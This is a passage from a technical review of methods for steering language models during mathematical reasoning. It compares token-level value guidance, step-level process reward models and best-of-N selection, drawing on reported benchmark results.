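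|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The intermediate values cancel over a whole solution, because the value after one token is the value before the next. This leaves the final value, which is 1 or 0, divided by the value of the prompt. If the base model solves the problem half the time, every correct solution becomes twice as likely and every wrong one becomes impossible. Generating complete solutions and discarding the wrong ones would give the same distribution.

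The cancellation also justifies defining value as if the unsteered base model writes the rest of the answer, even though steering continues. Under the conditioning rule, the product cancels only if value is defined this way. Rashid and colleagues gave up an exact match with their target policy because it required a sum over all possible completions. The value is such a sum, and training a scorer shifts the computation needed to estimate it from decoding to training.

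The two rules agree closely in the table only because of the numbers chosen. Conditioning depends on the ratio of two values, whereas the exponential rule depends on their difference. If, on a hard problem, one token has a value of 0.02 and another 0.01, conditioning doubles the odds of the better token, but the exponential rule at λ = 2 raises them by only 2 per cent. Doubling them would take a λ of about 69, which would multiply the odds of A over B in the table by about 10¹⁵, so no single λ suits both cases. The exponential rule also never fully excludes a dead end, because a token with a value of 0 keeps its base weight.

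### Averaging before or after the exponential

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, trace the difference to the order of two operations. Controlled decoding averages the reward over the base model's completions and then takes the exponential. Ordinary reinforcement learning for language models weighs the reward of the whole answer against the drift accumulated over the whole answer, and the best policy for that objective takes the exponential first:

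π(z) ∝ p(z) · E[exp(λ · R)]

Here R is the final reward, and E is the average over the base model's completions after z. Zhou and colleagues write 1/η for λ.

When the reward is 1 or 0, a share V of the completions contributes exp(λ) to the average and the rest contribute 1, so the average is 1 + V · (exp(λ) − 1). For token A at λ = 2 this is 5.47, whereas exponentiating λ times the average reward gives exp(1.4), or 4.06. As λ grows, the leading 1 stops mattering and the formula approaches the conditioning rule. At λ = 10, the setting that Zhou and colleagues normally use, it already gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04 in the example. Controlled decoding at the same λ gives token A a probability of 0.996, and its KL divergence from the base model at this token is about three and a half times as large.

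With graded rewards, averaging rewards before exponentiating them can even make the decoder favour the wrong branch. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, one branch always earns 0.1, while the other earns 1 in 5 per cent of completions and 0 otherwise. The averages are 0.1 and 0.05, so with a large enough weight controlled decoding always takes the first branch and never earns the reward of 1. Averaging the exponentials also resolves a similar objection by Rashid and colleagues, who compare a branch that is equally likely to earn 6 or -6 with one that always earns 4. At λ = 1, the first branch then gets 3.7 times the weight of the second.

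With a verifiable reward, both formulas increase with V, so they rank the candidate tokens in the same order and this reversal cannot happen. If the values are exact, taking the highest-value token at every position would solve any problem that the base model can solve. The value starts above 0 for such a problem, and it never falls because the best candidate's value is at least the average over candidates. The final value is either 0 or 1, so it must be 1. In mathematics with checkable answers, the choice between the formulas therefore affects how strongly the decoder favors the higher-value token for a given difference in value, and how much damage a scorer error can do.

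### Learning the chance from final answers

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, showed that labels for finished solutions are enough to train such a scorer. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on GSM8K and sampled 100 solutions to each of the 7,473 training questions. They labeled every token in a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. By the same averaging argument as for CD-FUDGE, the best prediction for a prefix is the share of sampled solutions starting with it that reach the right answer. But a long prefix usually occurs in only one of the 100 solutions, so the network averages over several outcomes only to the extent that it gives similar prefixes similar scores.

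The resulting scorer can rate a prefix at any token, but Yu and colleagues used it to choose whole lines. The base model proposes K next lines in total, the scorer rates each at its end, and the best few are kept and extended. The table compares the percentage of problems solved this way with the percentage solved when the same scorer chooses among K finished solutions. In the Game of 24, the solver must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once.

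| Task and base model | Greedy decoding | Best of 20 finished | Guided by line, K = 20 | Best of 100 finished | Guided by line, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7B | 38.6 | 65.5 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 58.4 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Game of 24, Llama2-7B | 11.0 | 65.3 | 78.7 | 95.3 | 98.3 |

Most of the improvement over greedy decoding comes from having the scorer at all, and guidance during the solution adds a smaller gain that shrinks as K grows. Yu and colleagues also report the best result over several numbers of retained candidates, which slightly overstates the benefit of guidance. With Llama2-7B on GSM8K and K = 20, keeping only one partial solution at each line lowered accuracy to 55.9 per cent, well below the accuracy of selecting among 20 finished solutions.

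The Game of 24 shows why one might score a partial solution by its chance of leading to a correct answer instead of by the correctness of its steps so far. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, the step 1 + 1 = 2 is correct arithmetic, but no combination of 2, 4 and 6 makes 24, so the value after this step is 0. When Yu and colleagues replaced their value model with a scorer trained on the correctness of each step, and kept one candidate out of 20, the success rate was 6.0 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for the value model. On GSM8K, where a valid step is nearly always a useful one, the two scorers worked about equally well.

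### Value guidance at every token

The experiments in *Q♯* test the central claim directly, because their scorer influences every token of a mathematical solution. The scorer, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, reads the prefix with a candidate token attached and predicts whether the base model will finish correctly. To collect training data, the current version of the scorer steers the opening of a solution and the base model writes the rest alone. Every prefix in the unsteered part gets a label recording whether the final answer is correct. The labels therefore reflect the base model's own chances of success, even from the kinds of prefixes that steering produces. Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure once and found no major gain from further rounds.

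They compared the method with controlled decoding on the GSM8K test set and on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. They measured accuracy using one sampled solution per problem.

| | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH, Llama 3 8B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 69.1% | 82.9% | 25.4% | 43.9% |
| Controlled decoding | 77.8% | 84.5% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
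| Q♯ | 78.4% | 85.1% | 27.1% | 46.7% |
| Drift (KL), controlled decoding | 6.39 | 7.43 | 15.27 | 26.8 |
| Drift (KL), Q♯ | 2.65 | 3.67 | 7.14 | 8.69 |

Q♯ raised accuracy in all four columns, and controlled decoding raised it in three. ARGS lowered accuracy on GSM8K in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. The two studies used different base models and sampling settings, so their figures can't be compared directly. But gains from the other methods are what one would expect if the problem with ARGS is its score, and they count against any general claim that token-level guidance fails on derivations.

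The evidence favoring Q♯ over controlled decoding is weaker on accuracy than on drift. Q♯ leads by 0.6 points in both GSM8K columns and by 2.2 and 1.4 points on MATH, where each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points because it is based on 500 problems. Its drift is roughly a third to a half that of controlled decoding. On a validation set from GSM8K, a large weight made controlled decoding perform worse than the unguided model, while Q♯ stayed stable, which fits the calculation at λ = 10 above.

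The order of averaging may not fully explain the lead. Zhou and colleagues say that controlled decoding also differs from Q♯ in using squared error and a fixed set of training texts. When they trained Q♯ with squared error instead of a loss meant for probabilities, it scored 0.9 points lower on GSM8K validation problems and 2.0 lower on MATH, about as much as its lead in the main comparison. Training on every prefix of the unsteered part, instead of one prefix per solution, added 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH, and the second round of data collection added a little over 1 point on each.

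A small scorer can help a much larger model. On MATH, the 1-billion-parameter scorer raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent, and the 3-billion-parameter scorer raised it to 64.1. With the same scorers, Llama 3 70B gained only 0.8 and 1.1 points.

The benefit of steering also depends on how the final answer is chosen. Zhou and colleagues had the scorer pick the best of eight complete solutions, first from the unguided base model and then from the guided one. Accuracy was 85.9 and 86.0 per cent with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, and 54.0 per cent both times with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. When a majority vote chose the answer instead, guidance added 2.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH. Value guidance clearly improves a single solution, but it adds almost nothing when the scorer also picks the best of eight.

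Zhou and colleagues also used an artificial task in which one early choice determines whether the answer is correct. The prompt describes a graph with several paths leading out from a central node, and the language model must write the path to a given end point. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model a shortcut, which is to pick the first node at random and then follow the path correctly. With five paths, each first node has a base probability of 0.2, and its value is close to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The conditioning rule therefore gives the right node a probability close to 1 at the only token where guidance is needed. Q♯ and controlled decoding both came close to perfect accuracy. Of the methods that retrain the base model, REINFORCE and RPO did no better than picking the first node at random, and DPO ended with zero accuracy.

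### A token-level value used in long blocks

Several of the same researchers applied the idea to models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million reasoning traces for about 45,000 problems. For each problem, they sampled 14 solutions from four sizes of the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, cut each solution at four random points, and had the smallest of the models write a new ending from each cut, which gave 56 labelled completions per problem. The method does not require defining where a step ends. The value model predicts whether a prefix will lead to a correct solution, an incorrect one, or one still unfinished at the length limit, and the prefix's value is the predicted probability of "correct".

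During decoding, however, Wang and colleagues use this score only once every 4,096 tokens. With a budget of 256, the search generates 256 blocks at a time, keeps the better half and extends each of those in two ways. A vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their values, then decides the answer. The test set was 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two high-school competitions, AIME and HMMT. All figures in this table use the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a budget of 256, and they are useful only for comparison with one another.

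| Scorer | Vote among finished solutions | Search by blocks, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 39.7% | – |
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model, 1.5B, same data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| Math-Shepherd process reward model, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |

The full method beats a plain vote by 6.0 points, of which 3.5 come from weighting the votes and 2.5 from steering. Comparing the value model with the Bradley-Terry model tests the training target fairly well, since the two have the same size and source of data. The value model leads by 3.4 points with search and by 2.6 when both only weight finished solutions, so the target matters mostly for judging complete work. The Bradley-Terry model also improved under search, although it had learned only from comparisons between complete solutions. Wang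 and colleagues suspect that the two process reward models did poorly because other groups had trained them on texts unlike these long traces.

In a control that isolates the effect of steering, Wang and colleagues ran the same search but kept blocks at random, with the value model still weighting the final vote. Selection by value beat random selection at every budget, and a half-and-half mixture fell roughly in between. Some of the benefit may come from shorter solutions, however. The base model often reached its limit of 16,384 tokens without an answer, and since the scorer counts unfinished solutions as failures, it gives higher scores to prefixes likely to finish within the limit. Guided solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, against 12,793 for unguided ones.

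The block-size experiment casts doubt on applying the value at every token. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues varied the block from 16 to 16,384 tokens, and 4,096 was best at all three budgets they tried. Accuracy fell with smaller blocks, although the scorer had learned a value for every token. They did not test token-level guidance in this comparison, because of the computation needed to call a scorer at each token and because errors in an imperfect value model might cascade. Using an exact value more often would not reduce accuracy, so the decline reflects either the learned scorer or how a search that keeps only the better half of its blocks reacts to small differences, and it does not contradict the conditioning rule.

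### Which model continues

Under this definition, the score depends on the model that finishes the derivation. A correct substitution that leads to a messy integral may have a value of 0.9 for a model that is good at integrals and 0.1 for one that isn't, and a reader can't tell from either value whether the substitution was a good idea.

In some cases the value has nothing to do with mathematics. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that 50 per cent of Olmo-3-7B's correct answers to MATH problems begin with a period and two line breaks, compared with 14 per cent of its incorrect ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing this opening multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 3.6. The link appears to be partly causal, because fixing the first two tokens multiplied the model's accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 on five benchmarks. A perfect value model would therefore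 reward this opening.

This dependence is arguably appropriate for steering, because the model being steered has to write the rest and its habits matter, including those triggered by punctuation. It is a disadvantage when the scorer has learned from one model and guides another. Wang and colleagues trained their value model on endings written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, then used it to guide larger ones. It beat a plain majority vote by 5.9 points on the 7-billion-parameter model but by only 1.4 on the 14-billion-parameter model, which did worse on AIME 2025 with guidance (59.6 per cent) than without (67.0). The larger models also had a smaller budget, which may account for some of the decline. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing difference between the models' traces and recommend retraining the scorer for stronger models, which they think requires few enough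 resources to be practical.

### False lines with a high value

A value model can also predict the outcome accurately and still barely penalise a mistake. Take again the slip from 2x − 2 = 10 to 2x = 10 − 2. A base model that regularly substitutes its result into the original equation will detect the mismatch and correct the error. If it does so 80 per cent of the time, the false line has a value of 0.8. If the correct line has a value of 0.95, conditioning raises the odds of the correct line over the false one by a factor of only 1.19.

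This mild response is appropriate if only the final answer matters, since the slip does little harm. It is unacceptable in a proof, where the argument itself is the result. Defenders of value guidance can reply that the reward is then at fault. If the final check accepts only proofs in which every line holds, a prefix with a false line that cannot be corrected has a value of 0. Value guidance is therefore only as strict as the final test, which in these experiments is usually a match with a known answer. Yu and colleagues found Game of 24 solutions with wrong intermediate steps but right answers, and they suspect the same happens on GSM8K. Neither they, Zhou and colleagues, nor Wang and colleagues tested written or formal proofs.

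Learned scorers add errors, but single cases are hard to interpret. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the value model gave 0.337 to a block with a serious algebraic error early on, and the solution never recovered. They take this as a sign that mistakes are hard to detect in otherwise coherent reasoning. But a score of 0.337 means that about two in three completions should fail, so one failure doesn't prove the score wrong. Only more completions from the same block would show whether the true chance of success was a third or close to zero.

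### Small differences and many rollouts

Most tokens in a derivation are nearly forced or interchangeable, and choosing between "so" and "thus" rarely changes the result. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured how much the choice of token affects the outcome. They took 500 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts and picked one position in each solution from the 5 per cent where the model was least certain of the next token. They then ran 128 rollouts for every candidate token with a probability of at least 1 per cent. The best and worst candidates differed in value by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by 14.1 points at the 90th percentile.

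Even these figures probably overstate the true differences. An estimate from 128 rollouts has a standard error of up to 4.4 points, and each position had more than five candidates on average, so the best and worst estimates would differ by several points even if all the true values were equal. But some of the variation is real. Yang and colleagues trained linear predictors on the base model's internal activations, and these ranked the candidates better than chance on held-out problems. Using the predictions to choose tokens also improved the success rate in a controlled experiment.

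In principle, the conditioning rule leaves the base probabilities unchanged at unimportant tokens, because the factor V(prefix, z) / V(prefix) is 1 when every candidate has the same value. This is harder with a learned scorer, because small prediction errors matter. Values of 0.57 and 0.50 should change the odds by a factor of 1.14, but an error of 0.07 in either prediction could cancel that 14% change or roughly double it. The graph task showed that the few decisive tokens are easier to score, but a scorer that acts on every token must also avoid making the others worse.

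Yang and colleagues used 347,520 rollouts to measure 500 positions, which is too many per position to repeat at every token of a training set. OVM, Q♯ and Value-Guided Search instead label each prefix with a single outcome and rely on the network to average over similar prefixes. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues labelled all their solutions using only the 7,473 known answers, whereas labelling each step took 2.6 million judgements by GPT-4.

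Labels from sampled completions carry little information when successes are rare. Wang and colleagues discarded roughly a tenth of their problems because all 56 completions had failed. A problem whose completions each had a 1 per cent chance of success would be discarded 57 per cent of the time. The guarantee that Zhou and colleagues prove for Q♯ also weakens when successes are rare, because its error bound grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the base model's chance of finishing correctly. Training data for value guidance is therefore most informative on problems that the base model already solves fairly often. For a theorem that it almost never proves, the values are still well defined, but nearly all of them are close to zero and the training data may contain no successes.

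## The view that only a complete step can be judged

A step in a derivation makes a claim that is right or wrong, unlike a token such as "=" or "the". Researchers who start from this observation wait until the base model has finished a step before they score it. In the strict form of this view, the score measures whether the new step is correct given the lines before it, whereas a value measures how likely the base model is to reach the right answer.

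Take the equation 2x − 2 = 10 again, and suppose the base model is writing the correct next line, 2x = 10 + 2.

| Line so far | Claim if the line stopped here |
|---|---|
| 2x | none |
| 2x = | none |
| 2x = 10 | false |
| 2x = 10 + | none |
| 2x = 10 + 2 | true |

A token-by-token judge must score every row, although only two rows contain a claim. Taken literally, "2x = 10" is false, but penalizing it would steer the base model away from a correct line. Even a minus sign after the 10 would not show that the line is wrong, since 2x = 10 − (−2) is also correct. A step-level judge scores the line once, after it is finished.

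This argument rules out token-level judgments of correctness but not token-level predictions of success, because the value is defined even after an incomplete step such as "2x =".

Steering by steps works like blockwise guidance, except that each sampled candidate is one complete step instead of a fixed number of tokens. *KV-Rescue* (2026) calls this stepwise best-of-N. The method needs a rule for where a step ends, and many systems use line breaks.

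### GRACE

Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, gave an early statement of the view. They call the correctness of a next token "often ill-defined" and apply the Bayes' rule behind FUDGE to whole steps. With s for a candidate step and D for the score from a trained discriminator, the target is

π(s) ∝ p(s | prefix) · exp(D(prefix, s))

D rates whether s is correct given the solution so far, whereas FUDGE's scorer predicts how the text will end. In practice, the method samples 10 or 20 candidate steps and keeps the one with the highest (1 − β) · log p(s | prefix) + β · D(prefix, s), where β is the discriminator's weight.

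The training labels come from worked reference solutions. Khalifa and colleagues sampled solutions with wrong final answers and aligned each with the reference, step by step, using an algorithm that allows for missing and extra steps. For arithmetic problems, they then compared the values after the equals signs. If the reference has 20 + 5 = 25 where the sampled solution has 40 + 5 = 45, they labeled the sampled step wrong and used the reference step as the correct alternative after the same prefix. They also labeled extra steps wrong, even true ones, so the discriminator probably learns something about usefulness as well as correctness.

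Each training example thus contains one correct and one wrong step after a shared prefix, and the loss falls to zero once the correct step scores higher by a margin of 1:

loss = max(0, 1 − [D(prefix, correct step) − D(prefix, wrong step)])

On development problems from GSM8K, guidance with the comparison loss solved 38.2 per cent, against 16.8 per cent when the discriminator learned to label each step separately as correct or incorrect. The comparison loss trains the discriminator to rank candidates that follow the same prefix, which is all it has to do during decoding.

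The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MultiArith is a set of elementary word problems. The majority votes use 40 solutions with FLAN-T5-Large (778 million parameters) and 20 with LLaMA-7B.

| Method | GSM8K, FLAN-T5-Large | GSM8K, LLaMA-7B | MultiArith, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.9 | 12.9 | 54.0 |
| Stepwise choice by base probability alone | 27.5 | 12.5 | 57.9 |
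| GRACE | 34.3 | 16.2 | 84.9 |
| Majority vote, unguided solutions | 33.3 | 20.7 | 78.9 |
| Majority vote, GRACE solutions | 36.3 | 30.9 | 94.6 |

The second row is the most useful control because it samples steps in the same way but sets β to 0. The discriminator raises accuracy over this control by 6.8, 3.7 and 27.0 points. Accuracy fell again as β approached 1, so the base model's probabilities contain information that the discriminator lacks. On GSM8K, one guided LLaMA-7B solution was less reliable than a vote among 20 unguided ones.

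Khalifa and colleagues checked the reasoning as well as the answers. Among 200 questions that both greedy decoding and GRACE answered correctly, a human annotator found a major mistake in 18 of the greedy solutions (9 per cent) and 10 of the guided ones (5 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 grade prefixes from about 1,300 questions, and it accepted 53.5 per cent of the guided ones and 46.5 per cent of the greedy ones. However, they told it to judge whether the solution so far would lead to the correct answer, which is closer to judging value than correctness.

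The case against token-level control rests on reasoning alone, because Khalifa and colleagues never ran FUDGE or any other token-level method on these problems. Their experiments show that step-level guidance helps, but not that it helps more than token-level guidance. The later gains of Q♯ on GSM8K also count against the idea that scoring every token is hopeless.

### Where the step labels come from

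A model that scores individual steps is now usually called a process reward model, or PRM. GRACE needed a worked solution for every training problem, but most later PRMs take their labels from one of three other sources.

Human annotators can label each step, but this is slow and expensive. PRM800K, the best-known collection of these labels, contains about 712,000 step labels for 98,000 solutions.

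Rollouts replace the annotators with sampling. A model writes several completions, often eight, from the end of each step, and a program checks their final answers. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Math-Shepherd, a widely used dataset, takes this approach.

The third source is a language model that reads the solution and looks for the first error. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that untrained judges are erratic. Changing a few words of the instructions could move a judge's score by three or four points, and some judges got stuck in loops or solved the problem themselves instead of checking it. The researchers then fine-tuned judges on 1,000 written checks whose verdicts matched human marks. The resulting 14-billion-parameter PRM located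 errors better than a conventional PRM built from the same model and trained on all of PRM800K. Its checks are typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Generating one might be feasible for each step but hardly for each token, which is a practical argument for judging steps.

Unlike the other two kinds, rollout labels estimate a value. If a completion from some step succeeds with probability v, eight rollouts give that step a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − v)⁸. A false step from which the completing model recovers 30 per cent of the time therefore gets the label "correct" 94 per cent of the time. A correct step in a hard problem, from which only 10 per cent of completions succeed, gets the label "incorrect" 43 per cent of the time.

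These errors depend on the model that writes the completions, and a better model can make the labels useless for finding mistakes. *Athena* (2025), a paper on reasoning about text and images, reports a preliminary trial with a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, a type that often notices and repairs its own errors. When this model wrote the completions, more than 98 per cent of the steps were labelled correct.

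### The "Lessons" study

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, examines this confusion in detail. It defines a PRM as a judge of whether the current step is correct, a fact already determined by the text. It argues that rollout labels instead train the PRM to act as a value model.

They had seen this problem in their own work, where PRMs trained on a large rollout dataset were worse at finding errors than one trained on the much smaller PRM800K. They then trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source and ran two tests. In ProcessBench, the PRM has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and its answer is checked against human labels. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its success rates on flawed and flawless solutions. In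 the best-of-8 test, the PRM chose among eight complete solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the reported accuracy averages the results on seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | F1, GSM8K part | F1, Omni-MATH part | F1, average of four parts | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
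| Judging model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human marks, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two rows with Qwen data give the cleanest comparison, because only the labels differ. Rollout labels did better than the judging model's labels on GSM8K and much worse on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the test. This fits the arithmetic above, since many correct steps look like failures on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the PRM with rollout labels classified only 54.4 per cent of flawless solutions as flawless, compared with 95.4 per cent for the PRM with the judging model's labels. Human labels gave the best overall results with the fewest solutions, but the solutions were different, so the labels may not explain the whole lead.

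Best-of-8 reversed the order of the last three rows, though the differences are at most one point, and a plain majority vote beat all four PRMs with 66.2 per cent. Still, Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the reversal. Best-of-N counts a solution as a success if its final answer is right, however bad the reasoning, so a strict PRM does not score higher for rejecting a flawed solution with a correct answer. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on human marks located the error in 38.2 per cent of cases and the one trained on Math-Shepherd in 3.8 per cent, averaged over the four parts.

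Zhang and colleagues conclude that rollout labels are inferior, and their figures support this for finding errors. But ProcessBench tests whether a model can judge correctness, so even a perfect value model would fail it whenever the base model could recover from a mistake. Rollout labels were at least as good as the others for predicting which solution has the right answer.

Some published PRMs seem to have drifted towards scoring answers. In four of them, the lowest step score fell on the final step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions. The lowest score largely determines which solution such a PRM selects, so the selection was often based on the outcome.

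The scores should also be combined differently under the two meanings. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the earlier ones, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying the scores makes no sense if they are values, because a solution with values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 is certain to succeed by the end, but the product is 0.27. Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last score for PRMs with rollout labels and report that it worked significantly better, but their detailed results are less clear. For three published PRMs trained by the Math-Shepherd method, the last score gave best-of-8 accuracies of 64.1, 63.9 and 63.1 per cent, and the product gave 64.2, 64.2 and 64.9 per cent.

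To improve the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judging model agreed on where the first error was. About 40 per cent of the solutions passed, and a PRM trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Rollout labels also worked best when a step was labelled wrong only if all eight completions failed, and performance declined as more successes were required to label a step correct. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they built using these findings reached an average F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6 per cent, which was higher than the accuracy of majority voting.

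The usage that Zhang and colleagues criticise has persisted. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far, which is a value. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) describes a PRM as a proxy for both accuracy and human preference. Readers therefore cannot reliably tell what a score measures from the label "PRM" alone.

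### Choosing the best step each time

Zhang and colleagues also used their PRMs to guide generation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed eight candidates for each step, and the search kept the one the PRM scored highest. They compared this with best-of-8, in which a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model, trained to score whole solutions, chose one of eight. The accuracies are averages over the same seven benchmarks.

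| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One unguided solution | 57.4% |
| Majority vote among eight | 62.5% |
| Step search, 7B PRM | 63.5% |
| Step search, 72B PRM | 66.6% |
| Best-of-8, 72B outcome reward model | 66.5% |

Step search with the larger PRM gained 9.2 points over a single unguided solution but only tied with choosing among finished solutions. The second comparison changes both the scorer and the timing of the scoring, so it cannot isolate the benefit of intervening at each step. Running best-of-8 on the finished solutions with the same 72B PRM would have come closer to isolating it.

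One explanation that Zhang and colleagues offer is that a series of correct steps may not lead to the answer, which bears directly on the step-level view. For this reason, they consider value models particularly well suited to search, and they suggest combining value scores with scores for step correctness.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

The worth of a step in a derivation lies partly in what it makes possible later. *HyperGuide* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computing cos θ · cos 2θ · cos 4θ for θ = π/7. The usual first step, turning the product into a sum of cosines, is valid but makes the expression no easier to evaluate. Multiplying the product by sin θ instead lets the double-angle formula reduce it to sin(8θ)/8. Since sin(8π/7) = −sin(π/7), the original product is −1/8. A perfect judge of correctness would give both first steps full marks, so its scores would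 not favor the second. This limitation can greatly reduce performance, as in the Game of 24 result of Yu and colleagues, where a scorer of step correctness did far worse than a value model.

Liu and colleagues still guide the model one step at a time, but they do not judge whether each step is correct. During training, they sample several possible next steps and estimate a score for each from the continuations that follow it, where lower is better. A successful continuation is scored by its number of steps, and a failed one receives a fixed penalty. A small network then learns to predict a direction towards a candidate with the lowest score in an abstract space of partial solutions. While the model writes, the method inserts this direction as an artificial token after every completed step, so it does not need to sample or rank candidates.

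HyperGuide solved 77.5 per cent of 500 competition problems from MATH with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generating an average of 359 tokens. Step-level beam search with an OVM scorer solved 74.6 per cent with 4,754 tokens, and ordinary prompting solved 70.0 per cent with 527. On programming problems, the two guided methods performed about equally, at 24.4 and 24.9 per cent. This is only indirect evidence about steering a frozen model, because Liu and colleagues also trained an adapter that changes the language model. The results still show that guidance between steps can work without judging whether the last step was correct.

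The other reply to the objection is to score correctness and promise separately. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, trained one model, BiRM, with two outputs. The first estimates whether the steps so far are correct and learns from labels by DeepSeek-V3. The second estimates the chance of eventual success, and its labels come from eight rollouts per step. The search ranks partial solutions by

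score = correctness so far + β · chance of success

The idea comes from A*, a shortest-path algorithm that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining. In a preliminary test of error detection, a correctness model did better on early steps and a value model did better on later ones. BiRM beat both throughout.

The next table shows the percentage of problems solved by step-level beam search with 100 samples in total. Chen and colleagues report the best result over several beam sizes, averaged over three runs.

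| Scorer | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 91.2 | 82.7 | 60.1 | 41.1 |
| Correctness only (PRM) | 88.4 | 80.3 | 60.7 | 42.3 |
| Correctness and promise (BiRM) | 91.7 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 46.1 |

Adding promise to correctness improved results in every column, by 1.8 to 5.1 points. The search experiment did not test promise alone, so it does not show whether correctness adds anything when the scorer already estimates the chance of success. The best evidence that it does comes from choosing among 128 finished solutions to each MATH-500 problem with Qwen2.5-7B. A PRM trained on rollout labels and one trained on correctness labels each reached 60.3 per cent, while BiRM reached 62.4.

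The weight β sets how much a candidate's chance of success counts relative to its correctness. Suppose one candidate is valid but a dead end, with a correctness of 1 and no chance of success, and another contains a false line that the base model repairs 80 per cent of the time, with a correctness of 0. They score 1 and 0.8β, so the search prefers the dead end whenever β is below 1.25, which is the wrong choice if only the final answer counts. In a proof, neither candidate is acceptable as it stands, but a weighted sum can only rank them.

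Scoring whether an idea is promising separately from whether a calculation is correct also requires two kinds of label. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) divides each step into a plan and its execution and scores them one after the other, but it labels both by whether at least one rollout succeeds, so both scores measure promise.

Chen and colleagues found that, even with separate labels, step-guided search was sometimes less accurate than repeatedly sampling complete solutions with the same computing budget. They attribute this to the scorer's errors.

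## The view that only finished solutions should be scored

The simplest alternative to steering a derivation is best-of-N, which lets the base model finish several solutions and then chooses among them. It has proved hard to beat. Zhang and colleagues found that step search with a 72-billion-parameter PRM only tied with best-of-N, and Zhou and colleagues found that token-level steering added almost nothing once their scorer could pick the best of eight solutions.

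A finished solution is easier to score because it contains the final answer and every line that leads to it, while scoring a prefix requires predicting lines that do not exist yet. If a wrong score makes a search discard the only sound prefix at line 3, the search can't recover that argument later. Best-of-N would complete the same solution before scoring it. The N solutions are also independent, whereas the survivors of a search often share most of their lines, along with any undetected errors in them.

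### What a step score might mean

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) test this view in detail in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They start from an idealized score that is 1 if at least one continuation of a prefix leads to a correct solution with valid steps, and 0 otherwise. This score is close to the best-completion standard of Rashid and colleagues and differs from the value under a particular base model. A PRM's score then estimates the probability that the prefix can still succeed, and the right search method depends on how good that estimate is.

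| Scenario | Scores of unfinished solutions | Scores of finished solutions | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM as value function | Rank the next steps correctly | Reliable | Keep the best next step each time |
| PRM as terminal signal | Uninformative | Track correctness | Compare finished solutions only |
| PRM as noisy signal | Informative but often wrong | Track correctness | Unclear |

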